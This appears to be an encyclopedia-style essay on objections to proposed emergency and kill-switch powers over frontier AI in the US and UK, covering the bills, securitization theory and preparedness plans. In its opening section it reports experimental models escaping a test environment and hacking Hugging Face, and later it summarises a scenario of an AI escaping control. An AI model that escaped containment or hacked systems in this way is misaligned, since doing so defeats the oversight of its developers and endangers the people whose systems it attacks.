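# Objections to Emergency Powers over Frontier AI

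## What emergency powers over AI are and who objects to them

An emergency power is legal authority to bypass normal procedure, which an official may use only after finding or declaring an emergency. Many governments hold such powers for wars, epidemics and natural disasters. Since 2023, legislators, campaigners and researchers have proposed new ones for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws often define these models by the amount of computation used to train them. Most proposals would let a minister or cabinet secretary order a company to restrict, suspend or shut down a model.

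Supporters fear that an advanced AI system could help someone build a biological weapon, attack essential services or escape its developer's control. In 2026 they could cite events as well as forecasts. In July OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had left a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two members of Congress introduced a "kill switch" bill the same week, as Reason reported in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). In June a US government order had already taken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model offline. By autumn six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development, according to polling that Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier cite in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026).

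Emergency powers over AI draw objections both from people who oppose almost any AI regulation and from people who want much more of it. Judging these objections requires some care about exactly what each person opposes.

### Powers, framing, preparedness and ordinary rules

Emergency framing means describing AI as an emergency, whether or not anyone invokes a legal power. For example, around the start of December 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems could build themselves without human control. The remedies that 10 Downing Street announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* were an international agreement, a new cabinet committee and more openness from AI companies, none of which lets an official switch anything off. Some critics still object to the framing because they think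 it prepares the public to accept exceptional measures later, a process that scholars of international relations call securitization.

Emergency preparedness covers planning, detection and drills for a possible crisis, and it need not create any new coercive power. Examples include a hotline for laboratory employees who have seen something alarming and a rehearsal of who would call whom.

Ordinary regulation differs from both in that it applies all the time, under rules that companies know in advance, and no official has to find that anything has gone wrong. Licences, audits and incident reports are its usual forms:

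- The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, published a model bill in April 2024 with a licensing system. Developers of "high-concern" systems would need separate permits for hardware, for training, for holding a model's weights (its trained parameters) and for deployment, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, set out in *RTFB*.
- The FRONTIER Act, a US bill of July 2026, would require large developers to undergo an independent compliance audit every year, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*.
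- California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026).

A single bill often combines standing rules with emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act has audits and incident reports in its fourth and fifth sections and emergency orders in its eighth, so a critic can consistently welcome the audits and reports but reject the orders. Other critics object to the standing rules. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center for AI Policy's draft an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint is a ban or permit requirement that stops expression before publication, and US courts rarely allow it. His objection appears to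 be to the draft's permits, which developers would need even without an emergency, so removing the emergency chapter would not answer it.

### The five parts of an emergency power

Any emergency power needs a trigger, the condition that must be met before anyone may use it, and an official who decides whether that condition is met. If the official decides that it is, certain measures become available. A time limit sets when the measures lapse, and review lets a court or legislature overrule the official. A proposal can define one of these elements strictly and another loosely, so it helps to consider them separately.

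The FRONTIER Act has all five. Its trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary of Commerce decides whether to issue an order, and a final order requires a written finding. An order can suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or use inside the company. A provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal requires a fresh finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress receives a copy of every order. The bill would also make this the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe. It would therefore limit executive power as well as add to it, which critics who object to all "kill switches" tend to miss.

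Under another draft, the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether to issue an order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Anadolu Agency reports in *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* that an order might first limit access to a model, cut its computing power or disable one capability, and only then suspend the model or shut it down. The company would carry out the order itself, and no government office would be able to shut a model down directly.

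The British proposal, from the Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel, is blunter. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, would let regulations give a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that they run, in "an AI security or operational emergency". Operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge the decision in the High Court, Computer Weekly reported in *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Because the clause authorises later regulations, ministers would write much of the detail after Parliament had voted.

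One prominent bill is, strictly speaking, a prohibition rather than an emergency power. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary published by Sanders and Casar, describes a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, along with a pause on advanced AI development. Congress would impose both directly, without requiring an official to find an emergency first, and the pause would last until a new federal agency had its rules in place, however long that took. The bill belongs in the same debate because it would halt work because of a danger its sponsors consider pressing, and because several of the objections to emergency powers apply to it at least as strongly.

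Klaassen and Frazier complain that the kill-switch proposals leave unclear which official would use the switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

### The main proposals and how far they have got

| Date | Proposal | What it would do | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Center for AI Policy model bill (US) | Give a new federal agency emergency powers against imminent AI threats | Model text for legislators to adopt |
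| May 2026 | Shutdown amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Let a minister direct the shutdown of data centres or AI systems | Revived in the House of Lords; government resisted it |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (US) | Let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model | Proposed in Congress |
| July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Let the Homeland Security Secretary order a developer to limit or shut down a system | Introduced in the House |
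| September 2026 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development | Introduced in Congress |

The American bills will be hard to pass. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled theirs, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. President Trump was resisting calls for more oversight. That same month, ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to fast-track pending AI oversight bills, as ExecutiveGov reported in *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

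The British proposal has progressed further, though it has changed considerably. Sobel's amendment won the support of eleven MPs, including Conservatives, but the government did not endorse it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then took up the idea in the House of Lords and called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Ministers resisted, answering that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", as quoted in Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

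On 19 October the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, as Telecompaper reported in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers had rejected an off switch and sought information instead. Two critics objected for opposite reasons. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) read the clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Jack Miller, who works at a company that monitors its own AI agents, thought the clause far too weak. It covers incidents in which someone loses oversight or control of an AI agent, but Miller objects in *Cyber security* that reporting near misses, the best early warning available, would remain voluntary. MPs debated the bill again in late November,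 and around the start of December ITPro still described it as "upcoming" in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

### Preparing without new powers

Judging by two preparedness plans, one American and one Chinese, a government could do a lot about an AI emergency before anyone gets the authority to switch systems off.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024) examines how well the US federal government could detect and respond to fast-moving threats from AI. It considers three scenarios: a powerful system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each threat, it lists ways the government could detect and respond to it, then looks for gaps.

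In the loss-of-control story, for example, a company under competitive pressure lets its newest model take over much of its AI research, and early estimates suggest that the work is going ten times faster. A few frightened employees could warn the government, but they do not know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. The recommendations for addressing such failures are regular government interviews with laboratory employees, a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, a unit that forecasts dangerous capabilities, written response plans, and drills to test those plans.

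None of the ten recommendations is a power to shut down a model, but some would still worry a wary civil libertarian. Wasil and colleagues want resident inspectors inside AI companies, with privileged access to security-relevant information, and an unwilling company would presumably have to be compelled to accept them. Wasil and colleagues also suggest that plans might specify "triggers" for an emergency response, which could then easily be written into law.

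Wasil and colleagues' scenarios rest on five assumptions, including that AI could rapidly accelerate its own development and that developers may fail to control the goals of AI agents. They claim only that these assumptions are plausible, and that "a plausible threat to national security is worth taking seriously". That seems a good enough reason to set up a hotline, which costs little if the threat never arrives, but it does not automatically justify suspending a product that millions of people use.

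The Chinese plan builds on an existing system. According to Zhang and colleagues, China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases, which are prevention (including preparation), warning (including monitoring), response and recovery. Officials have applied these phases to natural disasters, severe accidents and disease. In February 2025, a new national plan put AI security on the same watch list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

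Zhang and colleagues think the early phases remain underdeveloped. They propose frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to adopt specified safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. Regulators would make these policies compulsory, so this part of preparedness would become ordinary regulation. They compare their priorities to fire safety, putting building codes that prevent fires ahead of fire escapes.

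Of the four phases, a shutdown order belongs to response, so by the time a minister signs one, prevention has failed and the warning may have come late. Nik Kairinos, who runs the company RAIDS AI, broadly supported Sobel's amendment but made much the same point about it, telling TechRound that if a system has to be switched off entirely, "the warning signs have already been missed". That is a reason to do the earlier work well, but since prevention sometimes fails, it is a poor argument against having the power.

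### Who objects, and to what

Civil-liberties critics mainly fear a government that can silence an AI system, or the people who publish it, on its own finding, and that monitors computing and research to know when to act. The most vocal of them on AI are libertarians, who distrust the remedy at least as much as the abuse it is meant to address. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that in the Hugging Face breach a system had by most accounts done what its operators directed it to do, and had found security holes along the way. He thinks it very unlikely that a government could use the AI Kill Switch Act quickly enough to stop an intrusion, and far more likely that someone would use it wrongly. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum, which would give "a sort of false baseline of safety".

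Mowshowitz, who favours regulating advanced AI, replied to Duffield that when critics call every bill an outrage, readers cannot tell the unconstitutional bills from the merely clumsy ones. He then read the Center for AI Policy's draft and found a fault that Duffield might also have seen. Officials would score permit applications partly on the applicant's reputation, and Mowshowitz feared they could use this discretion to exclude newcomers or people the government disliked.

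Economists who study competition start from a related worry about entrenchment, in which rules burden newcomers more than established companies and so protect the largest developers from rivals. A firm with a thousand lawyers can cope with a shutdown regime that a firm of twenty people cannot.

Open-source advocates fear that emergency powers could block the publication of models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so nobody can recall it after release, and a government that wants a working off switch therefore has a reason to prevent the release. Hugging Face was the victim of the July breach, but its head, Clem Delangue, drew a very different lesson from it than the bill's sponsors did. He argued that AI safety would come from open collaboration and from giving every defender broad access to AI.

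AI ethics scholars study harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions about jobs, credit or policing. Many suspect that talk of future catastrophe draws money and political effort away from addressing them. They often want the state to do more, through compulsory audits, enforceable rights for people affected by automated decisions, and liability for the companies that sell the systems.

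The opponents of emergency powers disagree about other AI regulation. Thierer's objection to minimum standards applies to compulsory audits nearly as much as to kill switches, and an open-source developer may fear the liability rules that ethics scholars favor more than a shutdown order that is never issued. If a legislature dropped its emergency clause and passed strict rules on present harms, it would please many of the ethics scholars but hardly any of the libertarians.

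## The objection to treating AI as a security threat

Critics of emergency framing think that describing AI as an emergency does damage even before anyone has drafted a bill. Their argument draws on securitization theory, which tries to explain how an issue stops being handled through ordinary politics.

### How something becomes a security issue

The standard statement of the theory is *Security* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde. In their account, a speaker makes a securitizing move by claiming that something threatens the survival of a valued object, such as a nation or the human species, and that only an exceptional measure can save it. The move succeeds only if an audience accepts the claim. For example, a minister might warn that a foreign power is about to attack and ask for authority to detain suspects without trial. The minister has securitized the issue only once parliament and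 the public accept the claim.

Securitization theory applies whether or not the threat is real. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out that a successful securitizing move shows only that the speaker was persuasive. A person can therefore believe that AI may kill everyone and still agree that politicians have securitized it.

Buzan and his co-authors generally wanted to move issues out of security and into ordinary politics, where people argue in public and under the usual rules. Critical Legal Thinking's *Securitization (Copenhagen School)* (2025) quotes their book's definition of securitization as "the move that takes politics beyond the established rules of the game". According to an article on E-International Relations, an academic website, they saw a resort to security as a failure of ordinary politics. Wæver had also warned in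 1993 that states might exploit the security label to expand their power without good reason.

They therefore preferred, over the long run, to return issues to ordinary bargaining, a process scholars call desecuritization. But that preference is compatible with exceptional measures in the short run, so the theory alone does not condemn every emergency power. Condemning emergency powers over AI requires a further argument about AI itself.

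### The argument and its first premise

The argument that critics usually have in mind goes roughly like this:

1. Describing AI as a security threat raises the stakes to survival.
2. When survival is at stake, fewer people get to decide and fewer questions seem permissible.
3. AI policy needs open dispute.
4. So describing AI as a security threat makes AI policy worse.

The first premise is too sweeping. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, examined twenty-five American texts about AI by government bodies, technical organisations and news outlets. They labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "regulation" and "adversary", and counted how often each code appeared. They then sorted the texts by a scheme that other researchers had devised for climate policy:

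| Framing | What the speaker describes | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A direct danger to the survival of something valued | Exceptional measures, including secrecy |
| Risk | Conditions that could lead to harm | Precautions and safety margins |
| Ordinary politics | A matter that governments can measure and adjust | Trade-offs against other goods |

The US government used both security framings. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up about 20 percent of the codes and "militarization" under 2 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up about 3 percent and "militarization" nearly 11 percent, and the report mentioned China 696 times.

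Part of the difference in these counts reflects subject matter, since a commission on national security will write about armies whatever it thinks of the danger. The researchers also picked government documents that already discussed AI alongside security or emerging threats, so they found only two texts that treated AI as ordinary politics, but we can't infer much from this about how common such texts are. Still, the Biden order shows that an official can discuss AI as a security matter without claiming that survival is at stake.

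Even speakers who invoke survival do not always ask for exceptional measures. Scientists meeting in Beijing in 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity", and asked for more technical research and a prudent system of international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells put the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, in the threat category instead, because it ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That seems a stretch, since the statement is one sentence long and its only request is that the risk be "a global priority", which a government could meet by funding research.

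Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think risk language can also do harm, by making insecurity feel permanent and leading people to police themselves. They would rather bring AI into conventional policymaking over time, and they think much of what reformers want already fits there. The Biden order, for example, required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results, much as regulators expect of drug and aircraft makers. But a government that wanted to register, monitor and control every AI system above some level of capability would probably have to securitize AI first. A power to suspend one dangerous model falls somewhere between these two cases.

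### Secrecy and who decides

The second premise needs a mechanism, because a large danger does not obviously leave fewer people in charge. Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* describes several. Once security agencies are in charge of AI, a government can tell outside experts that they do not know what its secret systems can do. It can declare the balance of risks and benefits a matter of national security and stop answering to the public for it. Commentators and policy groups without access to sensitive operations can no longer take part in the debate.

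All of these mechanisms work through secrecy, but claiming that AI threatens human survival doesn't require secrecy. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, an official could act on a finding of imminent catastrophe, but Congress and the courts could still examine the order. Few politicians use more alarming language about AI than Senator Bernie Sanders, and he invokes the threat to bring more people into the decision. In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, he complains that a handful of billionaires are rushing ahead "without democratic input or accountability".

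The part of the premise about permissible questions is harder to dismiss. Anyone who asks how much a pause would delay new medicines may hear that the risk of extinction outweighs any other harm. People may then stop asking, even though no law forbids the question.

### A prophecy that may fulfil itself

Leicht mainly objected to the idea that the security agencies are bound to take over AI. He was responding to "Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by the AI safety advocate Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper proposed a system modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to build a destabilising superintelligence. Leicht thought the paper should have argued for its assumption that the national security apparatus would soon play a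 leading role in AI.

In his account, the prophecy fulfils itself in stages, starting when prominent people predict that the government will take charge. Other groups then rewrite their own proposals in the language of security to stay relevant. Money and drafting time go to these proposals, and eventually people debate how to securitize AI and hardly anyone asks whether to. People who warned of a dangerous race may then help to start one, as competition between companies turns into competition between militaries and gives each side a reason to cut corners on safety.

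Leicht suspects that several groups gain from the prediction that the government will step in. The largest developers could use close ties with the government to shut out newcomers, and defence contractors could win long contracts. Safety advocates may have noticed that Republicans who dislike regulating a commercial product will more readily regulate a strategic one. Others perhaps make the prediction when they only mean that AI will be very important.

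He also gives evidence that the takeover was not inevitable. Defence spending on AI was small when he wrote. President Trump had recently announced Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, and had talked almost entirely about its civilian side. China seemed to be treating its AI companies more like carmakers than arms manufacturers.

This evidence is now out of date, because by the summer of 2026 the US government had ordered one model offline and Congress had a kill-switch bill before it. Those events could reflect a self-fulfilling prophecy, but they fit a correct prediction about as well. The bill also followed the Hugging Face breach, which would have alarmed legislators whatever essayists had written the year before. Leicht had conceded that an external shock could overcome the barriers he described. He also called it "a very reasonable position" to favour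 securitisation, as long as people argued for it and did not treat it as inevitable. That modest version of his view seems right. The stronger claim, that talk of a takeover helped cause one, would need evidence about what influenced officials, and he offers little.

### What open dispute is for

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) gives the best answer to why AI policy needs open dispute when nobody thinks the public should vote on how to build a bridge. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group. Their paper goes back to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop the Hiroshima bomb and later formalised risk analysis for nuclear power.

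In Starr's account, engineers estimate how likely a system is to kill people, and how many. Society then decides how much of that risk to accept, which sets a threshold above which someone must act. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he thought comparable to the accepted risks of everyday life. No calculation can show that the limit should be 100 rather than 50, because the choice depends on what people value. Starr considered it a sign of an autocratic society when technical experts made both the estimate and the choice.

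This supports the third premise but weakens the second. Khlaaf and Myers West say that Americans settled their nuclear safety thresholds through elected representatives, regulators and expert bodies, even during the Cold War. If the threat of nuclear war did not end public deliberation over nuclear safety, high stakes alone do not end such deliberation.

Khlaaf and Myers West think that the AI industry and its safety organisations have since taken over both of Starr's jobs. They argue that these groups have replaced strict engineering standards with vague ones of their own by invoking an arms race with China and speculative existential risks. Khlaaf and Myers West call this "safety revisionism", and their clearest example is the safety case. In traditional engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular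 setting. The threshold for "safe enough" is set beforehand, often as a number. For example, at the strictest of the four standard safety levels, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it has to act.

AI companies borrowed the term "safety case" but, on this account, left out the threshold a system must meet. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to help set targets, though a safety case is meant to prove that a system has met one. In other proposals, the claim to be proved is that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", with no probability or definition of catastrophe. A military official who sees the familiar term may approve a system that has never met a military standard. Khlaaf and Myers West point to Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon created to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence. It tested broad capabilities,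 with little of the usual safety engineering, and was replaced by a unit devoted to "rapid user-centric experimentation".

Khlaaf and Myers West make a good case that the vocabulary has become looser. It is less clear that talk of existential risk is to blame, because people who fear extinction mostly want to slow down, while those who fear losing an arms race to China want to adopt AI faster. Khlaaf and Myers West connect the two concerns by arguing that "safety" came to mean the control of hypothetical future systems, which let Vice President JD Vance dismiss it as "hand-wringing". That may be right, but a politician who wanted to build AI quickly might well have dismissed it anyway.

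Their method is also hard to apply to general-purpose models, the case that most worries supporters of emergency powers. They reasonably insist that engineers can judge safety only for a specific use. But a general-purpose model has millions of uses, including some its developer never imagined, so it has no single failure rate to compare with a threshold. Even if Khlaaf and Myers West are right that society never decided how much risk from AI to accept, a minister could not use Starr's tools to determine when to suspend such a model.

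Open dispute has limits too. A government should not publish instructions for making a pathogen or details of an unfixed security hole. But a legislature can keep those details secret and still argue in public about when an official may act.

### Humanity or the nation

Supporters of emergency framing can reply from the same body of theory. Scholars use the word macrosecuritization for attempts to treat something as a threat on a global scale, usually to humanity as a whole. In a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, Nathan Sears asked why states so often fail to do this. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, his main finding was that past attempts failed because the great powers put their own power and security ahead of humanity's survival. On this view, the critics are worried about the rarer mistake, since governments were more likely to neglect a danger to everyone than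 to overreact to it.

One reason, Buzan and Wæver suggested in 2009, is that people rally to a nation or a civilisation more durably than to humanity. This may be because a nation has rivals, which make it clearer who belongs to it, whereas humanity has nobody to fear except possibly its own machines.

A warning on behalf of all humanity need not set one nation against another. In May 2026, before talks between President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, called for top scientists to share technical information and agree on "AI redlines" for dangerous behaviour. In his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner also expects AI to be enormously powerful, but he wants to protect the free world, and much of the danger he describes comes from China.

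However, Sears's finding is a problem for his own side. If national framings usually win, a government that is warned of a threat to humanity may take the warning as a reason to develop powerful AI first. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells write that, at the extreme, a state might bomb a rival's data centres to stop it from gaining an insurmountable lead.

They add that national self-interest sometimes protects everyone. A government that fears terrorists with biological weapons may make its developers limit what their models can do in biology, which makes other countries safer too. Forcing companies to guard their models' weights against Chinese spies also keeps those weights from criminals. Biological disarmament is a precedent. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme so that its adversaries would be less likely to acquire such weapons, and states negotiated the Biological Weapons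 Convention only after they had begun to disarm for their own reasons.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effects depend less on whom a speaker wants to protect than on how the speaker defines the threat and which measures follow. The objection is therefore strong against people who describe AI as a race that one country must win, but much weaker against people who describe it as a danger that every country shares.

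### Senator Sanders's emergency

On 2 December 2026 Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress". The declaration had no legal effect, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). No vote followed the speech, and Sanders's bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. He plans to try again in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. Was the speech securitization?

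It certainly had a speaker and a threatened object. According to Common Dreams (2026), Sanders said that AI endangered "the very future existence of the human race", as well as jobs, privacy, children and democratic institutions. He did not claim to be an expert. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that he cited the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and a researcher at Anthropic, one of the companies he wants to restrain. Khlaaf and Myers West might object that he let technologists define the danger, but he took their estimates to an elected legislature and asked it to decide, which is close to the division of labour that Starr recommended.

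It is harder to find an exceptional measure in what Sanders proposed. A ban on superintelligence would be drastic, but he asked for it as an ordinary statute, which has to get through committees and votes and which courts can review. He also drew his comparisons from ordinary regulation, saying that if a restaurant made its customers sick, the health department would close it.

The restaurant is a better example than he may have intended. A health inspector can shut a kitchen without asking a legislature, and hardly anyone would call that securitization, because the inspector follows standing rules that every restaurant knows. Whether a shutdown power is exceptional depends on whether it bypasses normal procedure, not on how severe the shutdown is. Critics who treat every off switch as a step towards emergency rule overlook this, and so do supporters who think a comparison with restaurants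 justifies any off switch.

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde said little about audiences that form their own judgments, according to E-International Relations' *Security as a Normative Issue*, and later scholars have filled that gap. An audience can reject the claim that a threat exists, or accept the threat and reject the remedy. Much of the public seems to accept the threat, judging by the autumn polling on whether AI could destroy humanity. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a Gallup finding that 70 percent of Americans oppose data centres in their area, but this is weaker evidence because people may object to the noise or electricity use. But the audience that could grant Sanders's request is Congress, which has not done so.

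So the speech was a securitizing move that had not succeeded. Even if the next Congress passes his bill, it will do so by ordinary procedure, which on a strict reading of the theory is still not securitization. But the speech could make a later, real declaration less shocking to voters who have heard AI called a national emergency for two years. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, expects no presidential hopeful to be able to avoid AI in 2028, and whoever wins will have the power to declare emergencies, which Sanders lacks. Whether the evidence justifies the alarm is a separate question.

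Conversely, an order like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 can take effect without any official first persuading the public that survival is at stake. On the 1998 account, an official who acts that way has not securitized anything, because nobody made a claim to an audience. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells allow for a wider view, on which officials can also securitize an issue by handling it as a threat. Some scholars go further and look for securitization mainly in routine paperwork and surveillance. They might be more interested in the British government's October amendment on AI security incidents, which one critic read as a broad power to inspect AI companies, than in anything said on the Senate floor.

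The wider view fits the critics' fears better. If they fear officials who escape ordinary constraints, an unexplained order should worry them more than a speech that asks for a vote. Opponents can refuse when a senator publicly demands a pause, but once an official has signed the order, they can only appeal.

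## Vague triggers and overbroad powers

The legislature's wording of an emergency power determines which orders an official may sign and on what grounds. Critics often call the AI bills overbroad without explaining which part they mean. An emergency power is overbroad if its trigger covers cases that are not emergencies, or if it allows measures beyond what the emergency requires.

Vague triggers and overbroad powers are separate problems, and fixing one does not fix the other. Suppose a city lets its fire chief clear any building that the chief finds "concerning". The chief could clear a building over an untidy stairwell, and a shorter list of permitted measures would not help its owner. Now suppose the chief has to wait until a building is on fire, but may then demolish the whole street. That trigger is reasonable, but the power is far too broad, and a better definition of a fire would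 not protect the neighbours.

A vague trigger matters more when the power is broad, because it could then allow a raid rather than just a telephone call. A vague trigger also tends to become a broad one, because the official who wants to act usually gets to decide whether it has been met. But legislators can also make a trigger too strict. If an official has to prove that a disaster has already happened, the power comes too late to prevent it.

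### The 2024 model bill

The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) proposes the widest powers in this debate. The Center invited congressional offices to use the draft, called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in whole or in part. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, attacked it in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. His main objection was that the administrator of a new federal agency could shut down the entire frontier AI industry for six months without asking anyone. If the president then declared an AI emergency, the administrator could seize and destroy hardware and software, and post guards to keep people out of their own buildings. Chilson added that the bill would regulate even weather forecasting, and that open-source projects would have to identify and track all their users.

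The Center's director replied within weeks in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* (Green-Lowe, 2024), calling the article "deeply misleading". He wrote that the bill explicitly exempted weather models, that open-source projects would pay no application fees, and that the emergency powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill clause by clause that spring, and his notes settle some of this. Weather forecasting was on a list of specialised uses that qualified for a fast-track permit, so the developer of a very large weather model might only have had to fill in a form of less than two pages. That is a much smaller burden than Chilson implied, though slightly more than Green-Lowe admitted. On open source, Chilson was closer to the truth. Green-Lowe answered a complaint about tracking users with a point about fees. But officials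 would have scored an applicant partly on whether it knew the real identities of the people who received a model's weights, and a developer who posts weights for anyone to download cannot know that.

The disagreement over whether the period was six months or two is harder to resolve, because neither man quoted the clause that sets it, and Mowshowitz's notes on the emergency section cover only the president's powers. Green-Lowe's figure is more likely to be right about what the administrator could do alone, since he spoke for the organisation that wrote the bill. Chilson's six months might be the limit once the president had agreed. But most of the objection stands even if Green-Lowe is right, because by the Center's own account one appointed official could have used emergency powers against the industry for two months without the president's approval.

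The president's powers went further. As Mowshowitz summarised them, the president could declare an emergency for up to a year over an AI-related national security risk, and would need Congress only for a longer one. The government could then suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. It could also take any other action consistent with the rest of the statute that the administrator "deems necessary" against an imminent major security risk.

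This draft's trigger is too vague and its powers are too broad. Its national security trigger would almost always be met, because almost any frontier model poses some risk to national security. Its list of tools ends with whatever the administrator thinks necessary, so the other items are only examples and don't limit what the administrator can do.

Some of the bill's worst drafting was in its chapter on how the agency would make rules. If the agency tightened a definition related to frontier AI, a court could set the new rule aside only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so posed no major security risk, or that the administrator had exceeded his authority. The administrator, who held the emergency powers, could therefore widen the class of systems they covered with little check from the courts. If Congress struck down a rule, the agency could bring it back after changing one threshold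 or penalty by 20 percent. Chilson considered this chapter the most objectionable in the bill. Mowshowitz defended much of it, but he thought the 20 percent clause was "clearly shenanigans" and wanted it deleted.

Mowshowitz defended the emergency powers themselves by asking what critics would want the president to do after concluding that an AI system poses an imminent and perhaps existential threat. The president could ask Congress for a law, but Congress would not pass one in time. Mowshowitz suspects that in practice a president would shut the system down anyway. He dislikes states of emergency, but he thinks it is worse when officials act as if there were one and call it something else.

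That is a good argument for writing the power down. It supports an order to stop the dangerous project, which is much less than the draft allowed. It does not justify halting companies whose models threaten nobody, or letting an administrator invent further measures. The best case for a general halt would be an attack by AI agents that nobody could trace, since officials would not know whose systems to stop. Even then, they would need days, perhaps weeks, to find out, but it is hard to see why they would need a year.

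The Center for AI Policy published a successor, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2025, so the dispute over the first draft is now useful mainly to people drafting similar legislation.

### Disaster laws written for floods

Kevin Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute in October 2026, argued that emergency statutes already in force in many American states could cover AI, although legislators wrote them with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind. These statutes tend to define a disaster broadly, often including any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Many let a governor who has declared a disaster suspend regulatory statutes, restrict people's movements and commandeer private property.

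The trigger is vague and the power is overbroad, though nobody intended either. The term "man-made" made sense for burst dams and chemical spills, but it could also cover an AI model that a company has trained and not yet released, if the governor believes the model threatens lives. Legislators probably meant the power to take over property for things like boats and bulldozers, but the governor could then use it to take over the data centre where the model runs.

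Frazier thinks the danger from AI is real. He had just attended a Bay Area conference where employees of the leading laboratories described what their companies' models might do, and one speculated that swarms of AI agents could take hospital systems offline. Frazier accepts that a governor may one day have to respond to something like that. But he fears that officials will get used to invoking emergency powers before there is an emergency, in a country where 17 percent of people tell pollsters that advanced AI is almost certain to destroy humanity.

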